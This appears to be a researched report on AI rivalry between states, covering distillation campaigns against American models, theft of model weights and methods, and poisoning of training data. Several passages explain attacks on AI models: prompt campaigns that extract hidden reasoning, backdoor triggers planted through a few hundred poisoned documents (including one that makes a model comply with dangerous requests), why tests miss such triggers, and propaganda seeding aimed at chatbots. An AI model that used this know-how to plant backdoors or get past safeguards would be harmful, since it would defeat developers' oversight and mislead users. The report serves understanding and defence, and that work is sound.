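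For this reason some companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini print its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation made up afterwards may differ from the process that produced the answer, but it can still be good training material if the steps are sound.

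### Ordinary distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and its cloud business sells distillation as a service. Academics often distil commercial models for research, and Toner notes that companies generally accept this if the resulting model won't compete with their products.

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI developer uses distillation, and that the leading American ones distil Chinese open-weight models as well as their own. Distilling an open-weight model usually differs legally from distilling Claude or ChatGPT, because open-weight models often come with a licence that allows almost anything, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing systems.

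### What American companies and officials allege

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a tiny fraction of the cost. Soon afterwards, OpenAI began to raise the data extraction privately in Washington.

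In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On the same day, Google published its account of the campaign against Gemini. That account is weaker evidence about China than later summaries suggest, because Google attributed the extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state hacking groups it tracks.

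Anthropic published the most detailed report on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and American companies and officials say that the accused firms disguised their requests with resellers and large pools of accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the firms with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

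In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic alleged in a letter to two senators that there had been 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

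| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

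*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. The four figures in the table add up to 45.35 million. SCSP probably got the lower total by adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to Anthropic's rounded February figure of 16 million. Both totals rely on one company's attribution, and SCSP describes the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

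The number of exchanges also doesn't reliably show how much a copier gained. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than 1 percent of the February figure, but the Shanghai researchers needed only 10,750 examples for their project. A hundred thousand well-chosen pieces of reasoning could be more useful than millions of routine exchanges. Some of the traffic may also have come from engineers who wanted ordinary help with their code. This is less likely to explain MiniMax's behaviour. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

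The White House took up the accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). He promised that the government would share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren thought these steps resembled the ineffective American response to two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and would have preferred tighter chip controls. Kratsios also conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"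 campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that he added that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of building a system to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. Traces of an American model in a Chinese one would suggest that the Chinese model's training data included the American model's output. They would not show how much the Chinese model gained from that output, or that its developer collected it in a deliberate campaign, since the web is full of text generated by American models.

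The fullest government account came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the further allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

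The agencies also disputed the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, a figure that persuaded many people in 2025 that a leading model could be built cheaply. They said it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If they are right, the figure is a poor guide to what it would cost to build such a model without distilling an American one.

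In April, Toner had treated Beijing's role as an open question. The advisory says only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that awareness is different from direction. The evidence that Reuters published in November fits this wording. Its reporters found official documents that encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry, including a policy that eight government agencies issued in January 2026, but none that tells companies to distil American models.

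### What Chinese researchers have published

Most of the evidence for these accusations is in the private logs of American companies. For its November investigation, Reuters looked for evidence in China, using more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources show that distillation from American models has spread from university experiments into industry, where companies develop software to automate it and specialists prepare the training material. In a paper from February 2026, for example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

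These records are stronger evidence than a competitor's accusations, because the researchers describe their own work. But a published experiment with GPT-4o doesn't show that the institution behind it ran a covert campaign, or that a leading commercial model depends on one.

An earlier Reuters investigation, published at the end of July, covered more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers with military ties were widely using distillation. Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare, and its researchers wanted a model that could process sensitive source code on closed military networks. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a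 system that monitors social media.

In two other cases, the published descriptions don't identify an American teacher model. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology distilled an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone and keep working when communications failed. China's Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition in simulated naval operations. Engineers everywhere use distillation to fit models on small hardware. The American models that researchers did use, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or outdated by 2026. The papers therefore show that military researchers know the method and have used American output, but not that China's armed forces have acquired the best American capabilities this way.

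The PLA is more likely to benefit indirectly, through commercial models. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation's finding that the PLA has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek improved those models with Claude's output, the PLA benefits without having questioned Claude itself.

Anthropic warns that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. This is plausible because a copier collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals, so the copy may learn the original's skills without learning when to refuse. The copier could add its own safeguards.

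### China's replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations at every stage. The embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander". After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times added that the advisory offered no evidence.

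The ministry is right about distillation, which the advisory itself calls legitimate and useful. But this doesn't answer the allegation that companies used false accounts to get round access restrictions. Fedasiuk thinks the United States should punish the fraud and leave the technique alone. Chinese officials came closer to that distinction in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but told American officials they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

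Some people in the United States also see a double standard. American companies trained their models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission, and authors and publishers are suing them for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who noted the irony, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Just Security replies that the copyright owners can sue in American courts, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and face almost no consequences. It also argues that the US government has a security interest however badly American companies have behaved. That interest is a reason for the government to act, but it doesn't give the companies a much better moral claim to their models' output.

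### What the law forbids

The United States has no general law against distillation. The clearest violation is breach of contract, because customers accept terms that forbid using the model's output to build competing models. An American company would still have to enforce those terms against a firm in China that may have signed up under another name.

A claim for theft of trade secrets is less certain. Toner suggests that it might succeed if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. They may not qualify, because a trade secret has to be secret and the company sells these answers to the public. Prosecutors might do better with the law against unauthorised access to computers, given the alleged use of false credentials, but they could seldom bring a defendant in China to trial.

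Export controls did not cover the practice either when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba case in June. The government could instead put the companies on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence. The legal threshold for listing is low, but the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Freifeld. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that a House committee advanced in April. The bill would require the government to identify companies that extract capabilities from American models, publish a list of them and consider putting them on the Entity List. It would also allow the president to freeze their assets.

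A ban on distillation itself would be very hard to enforce, because any customer who has saved a model's answers can train another model on them without the original model's owner seeing it.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Toner told the Senate it was unlikely to be the primary factor.

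The advisory places distillation at the "core" of the companies' strategy, but that does not show how much of their models' ability comes from it. A company could build its whole post-training programme around an American teacher and still owe most of its model's ability to its own pre-training and engineering. The agencies may have classified evidence about what happens inside the companies. But Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in its article on the April measures that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

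Fedasiuk argues that DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough with R1 came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, although distillation helps Chinese companies get a model started on reasoning. If so, an effective defence against distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

SCSP warns that benchmark scores can show American and Chinese models converging without establishing why. It reads Epoch AI's chart as showing that the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the period in which the lead shrank came before late 2024, the earliest date the advisory gives for the campaigns, though it ended with the release of R1, which the agencies say DeepSeek trained partly on distilled data. The lead then grew in 2025, while several of the alleged campaigns were under way. Chinese companies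 may have distilled American models earlier than anyone has documented, and without distillation they might have fallen even further behind in 2025.

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the American material, and comparing the results. Only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth about two doublings of compute, which is a useful guess with a wide margin of error. A gain of that size would explain why the companies distill, but their own engineering could still account for much of their progress.

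Distillation also suits a follower better than a company that wants to lead. A developer can't collect answers to problems that no available teacher model can solve, and it has to start collecting again when a better teacher appears, as MiniMax allegedly did. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned in their paper that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teacher, but it requires compute that Chinese companies are short of.

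### What defences cost honest users

To stop distillation, a company has to pick out copiers among customers who send similar requests. This is difficult because a copier's individual accounts can look ordinary. In the Alibaba figures, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day over the 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily match. The evidence is in patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill.

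Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, 25,000 of them run by copiers, and its detector catches 95 percent of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 23,750 copiers' accounts and 99,750 others, so about four out of five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever copiers are a small share of the customers.

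Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because copiers most often exploited its programmes for these groups. Innocent students and small companies therefore have to prove more about themselves. Toner warns that clamping down on distillation is likely to flag legitimate use too, and that policies focused solely on distillation could harm American companies by restricting how they offer their products. Such policies could also divert resources from detecting more dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks. Companies might make fewer mistakes if they shared more information about suspicious accounts, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law.

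The September advisory goes beyond blocking accounts and suggests that companies give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or switch them to a weaker model without notice, and that they secretly alter the answers in confirmed cases. Google says it already has defences that can make a student model worse. Secrecy helps because a copier who doesn't know that the answers are bad may train on them. But an honest customer flagged by mistake won't know either. A programmer secretly switched to a weaker model may spend days looking for the fault in their own work instead of complaining or going to a competitor, as a blocked customer could.

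## Can a state steal a rival's models and methods outright?

Distillation can transfer only some of a model's abilities. A spy who breaks into the developer's network or recruits one of its staff could take much more. The main targets are the model's weights, the methods used to build it, its training data and the designs of the chips it runs on.

### What each target is worth

Stolen weights are useful immediately. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: the compute to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost $78 million to train. The owner can't see what the thief does with the copy or cut off access to it.

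Running a model for a whole economy or army takes far more chips than running one copy. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it could run a stolen American model only on a much smaller scale than the model's owner could.

Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear. If Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, China's own developers would match a model stolen today in about that time. At the pace METR measured, the best models a year after the theft would handle tasks about ten times as long as the stolen one could. The thief could prolong the benefit by training the stolen model further or using it to speed up research. Otherwise the thief would have to steal again, risking discovery each time.

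A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have trained better language models from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A country with good engineers but too few chips, like China, therefore has a strong reason to steal methods. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a method could still sell it.

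A method stays valuable until rivals find it independently or something better replaces it, which can take weeks or years. The most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Training data varies in value to a thief. Stealing web text gains little because anyone can collect it. Expert-written examples and human ratings of answers are more attractive, especially to Chinese developers, because China's industry for producing them is young. Chip designs are worth less to China because it lacks the most advanced factories. The software that makes thousands of chips work together is easier to put to use, because a thief may be able to adapt it to other hardware.

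### How well can a developer protect its weights?

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. These include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, wiretaps, planted job candidates and, at the extreme, an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. A company that blocks one kind of attack may still be open to the others, so RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

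| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
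| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit in level 4 relies on a model being much larger than its answers. A server limited to sending one megabyte a second could still send about 170,000 words of text each second, but it would take 46 days to send a four-terabyte file. A popular service sends far more text than that, so it would need a looser limit or many servers. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits could prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

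In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible with existing technology and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

Little public information exists about which security levels the leading laboratories meet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but they name no company. Even if most developers do implement these measures, the first two levels aren't designed to stop insiders or a determined intelligence agency.

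Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes for stealing them. Their experts rated human weaknesses, such as recruited staff and careless conversation, as highly exploitable by every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method, but researchers often make progress by discussing each other's work.

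### What have thieves taken so far?

The weights of at least one model that was among the best of its time have leaked irreversibly, according to RAND, which cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But in the five espionage and breach cases below, nobody has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, and no verdict that still stands finds that a thief acted for a state. Public cases are an incomplete guide. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

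In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner classes the material as algorithmic secrets and doesn't identify the attacker. The headline of the New York Times article she cites mentions fears that China could do the same, but doesn't attribute this theft to China.

Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department doesn't list model weights among the stolen material. While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build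 an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). No trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing infrastructure, but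 only in late 2023, months after he copied the files.

The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers say his company is defunct, so China may have gained little from the theft.

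The breach of Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers, shows how thieves can reach several laboratories through one contractor. In spring 2026 hackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used software library. Fortune (2026) links the breach to the hacking groups TeamPCP and Lapsus$ and doesn't mention a state. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The Next Web (2026) reports that about three terabytes were recorded interviews and identity documents, and that most of the rest was Mercor's source code. This casts doubt on Toner's statement to the Senate that much of the data could probably train advanced models.

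Even a small part of the data could matter if it revealed how the labs train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether its proprietary training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor had not confirmed how much data it had lost. None of these accounts mentions stolen weights.

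On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a restricted conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The only charge is intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But the complaint doesn't allege spying, and prosecutors left open whether the motive was profit, helping a foreign government or both.

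The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Later that month, Combs reported that the engineer had been released on bond (*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). State involvement remains unproven.

In early October 2026 the American start-up Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its staff tried for several days to break in directly, then turned to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and messages on the workplace chat service Slack, but not source code or model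 weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day.

Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it benefits from alarm about such breaches, and Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security. The Slack messages are still a real concern, because a valuable method can fit into one message. Staff used them to discuss the company's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, reports that an Anthropic developer had publicly resigned a month earlier, objecting that the company used ordinary services such as Slack for critical work. OpenAI had lost secrets through its internal channels three years before.

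### Does AI help the thief or the defender?

A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that gives access to something valuable, while a defender has to find and fix many. But a defender can examine its own source code, which outsiders usually can't see, and once it repairs a flaw, nobody can use that flaw again. States keep stocks of flaws that software makers don't know about, and these would lose much of their value if defenders found the same flaws.

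Finding a flaw doesn't help a defender, however, until someone repairs it. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw whose patch was more than two years old. In the Cathedral case, the flaws were in other companies' products, so Anthropic switched off the affected services and waited for the suppliers to fix the flaws. AI can speed up the search for flaws much more easily than it can get every supplier and employee to install an update.

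AI also lets attackers work faster. Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, with the model sometimes making several requests a second (SFist, *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers*, 2025). Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The hackers used an American company's model, so a state can benefit from the best models without having one of its own. Anthropic could observe the hackers and ban their accounts because they worked through its service, which would not have been possible if they had been running stolen weights.

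AI can also help after a break-in or against an insider. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out what the hidden recorder was, where it came from and who planted it. AI is less useful against an employee who memorises a method and takes a job elsewhere.

### How do leaks change the return on racing?

When secrets leak, a country that spends more on research also advances its rival. Suppose its developers halve the compute they need every eight months, a gain equal to 1.5 doublings of compute a year. If the rival makes no discoveries of its own but receives a fraction f of that gain in usable form, it gains 1.5f doublings a year and the leader's advantage grows by 1.5(1 − f).

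The table compares getting 10 percent more out of research with cutting leakage by a tenth (for example, from 50 to 45 percent) as ways to increase the lead. All figures except those in the last column are in doublings of compute per year.

| Share that leaks | Growth in lead | Added by 10% more research results | Added by cutting leakage by a tenth | Research slowdown that cancels the benefit of halving leakage |
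|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 67% |

When a fifth of the research leaks, doing more research adds four times as much to the lead as cutting leaks by the same percentage. When four-fifths leaks, the reverse is true. When half leaks, the two add equally to the lead, but 10 percent more research gives the rival another 0.075 doublings, while a 10 percent cut in leaks takes 0.075 away. A government that fears what its rival might do with powerful AI should therefore prefer security in that case, if the costs are similar.

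Better research and better security may have very different costs. Getting 10 percent more results could take far more than 10 percent more money, because the best ideas may be hard to find. The first security improvements are probably cheap, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the measures at the two lowest levels impose little operational burden. Higher levels can slow research, which is why the last column matters. If half of all gains leak, a company that halved the leakage would come out ahead as long as its research slowed by less than a third.

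Nobody knows the real value of f, and it differs between methods. If the rival would soon have found a method anyway, security only delays the rival until then. The rival also learns from published research, which better security doesn't prevent. A country that lost every secret would still keep whatever advantage it got from having more chips, because chips don't leak the way secrets do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for methods to involve measures such as government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These could be especially harmful to the United States, where more than a third of the top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Any who left for China because of the rules would take their knowledge with them.

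## Can a state corrupt what a rival's AI is built from?

A state can sabotage a rival's AI before it is built, by planting material that the rival's developers will collect and train on. It could also have its own companies give away finished models with something hidden in them, and wait for the rival's companies to install them.

### How training absorbs planted data

Someone who poisons training data controls a few of the examples, and the victim does the training. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Staheli (2026) described an attacker who knows that an organisation trains its language model on public web pages. The attacker writes blog posts and forum threads that look ordinary but link a particular term to a false definition. The organisation's software then collects them with its other training data.

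Suppose a few hundred planted pages contain the same rare phrase, followed each time by the same kind of text. Training on each of those pages shifts the model's weights in the same direction, and no other page counteracts the shift because the phrase appears nowhere else. The phrase becomes the trigger of a backdoor in a model that otherwise works normally.

Ordinary tests measure how well a model handles typical questions, which don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one text in a billion, a developer who runs a million test questions has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Even then, the developer would see only one strange answer among a million.

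A propagandist usually wants a model to repeat a false claim whenever anyone asks about a subject, not only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. The planted pages therefore have to compete with everything else people have written about that subject.

### How cheaply can an outsider reach the data?

Hundreds of early papers studied what poisoned data could do but assumed that an attacker could get it into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could. Some image datasets are only lists of links, so the pictures can change after the maintainer has indexed them. When a domain name in the list expires, whoever buys it can serve different pictures to every developer who downloads the dataset later. The researchers calculated that in 2023 an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01 percent of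 LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of the ten datasets they studied.

They also found a weakness in datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the copying followed a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a copy would stay in the dataset even after moderators removed it from the website.

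Carlini and colleagues did not poison anything, and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added a digital fingerprint for each file, which lets a developer check that the file hasn't changed. The check also rejects pictures that someone has harmlessly resized or cropped, and it doesn't protect against a page that was malicious when the maintainer first indexed it.

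### How much poison does a model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to describe an attack by the share of the data it required. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be protected by their size, because even 0.1 percent of their training text is an enormous amount.

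The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a passage of normal text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the model's output became after the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 points on their scale as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 points at every model size.

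The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also tried half and double that amount at the two smaller sizes. At 20 tokens per weight, the poison made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's roughly 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion, or about one token in 620,000. If an attack's success depended on the poison's share of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. At the 0.1 percent share that earlier work assumed, it would have taken about 155,000.

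This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If the pattern continues, poisoning will get easier as models grow, because developers will collect data from more places while the attacker's task stays the same size.

Gibberish is easy to test for but would make a poor attack, because the victim would notice it at once. In the same paper, the researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model to refuse dangerous requests, but planted examples in which it complied if a trigger followed the request. The number of planted examples again determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This attack would be harder in practice, because developers choose fine-tuning data much more carefully than web text.

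None of these experiments sabotaged a frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training and acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Earlier studies give conflicting hints about whether a backdoor would survive post-training. It is also unknown whether 250 documents could teach a model a complicated behavior, such as adding a subtle flaw to software written for a particular customer.

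Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. Developers therefore can't assume that more clean data will always help, and testing a suspicious batch by itself can give false reassurance.

### Has Russia poisoned the chatbots?

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, calls the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda,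 aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*), described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat Russian claims. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers that intent almost certain in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the ten leading chatbots it tested repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, however, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported that only 5 percent of chatbot answers supported the false claim they were asked about. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, or 8 percent, and only four of those used the sites to support disinformation.

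All 34 came from narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had described in detail. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds mainly the propaganda. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording them to get past the chatbots' filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as false. Their study was small, used only English, and took place on a single day. Since both groups chose their questions to provoke errors, neither figure measures how often ordinary users get propaganda.

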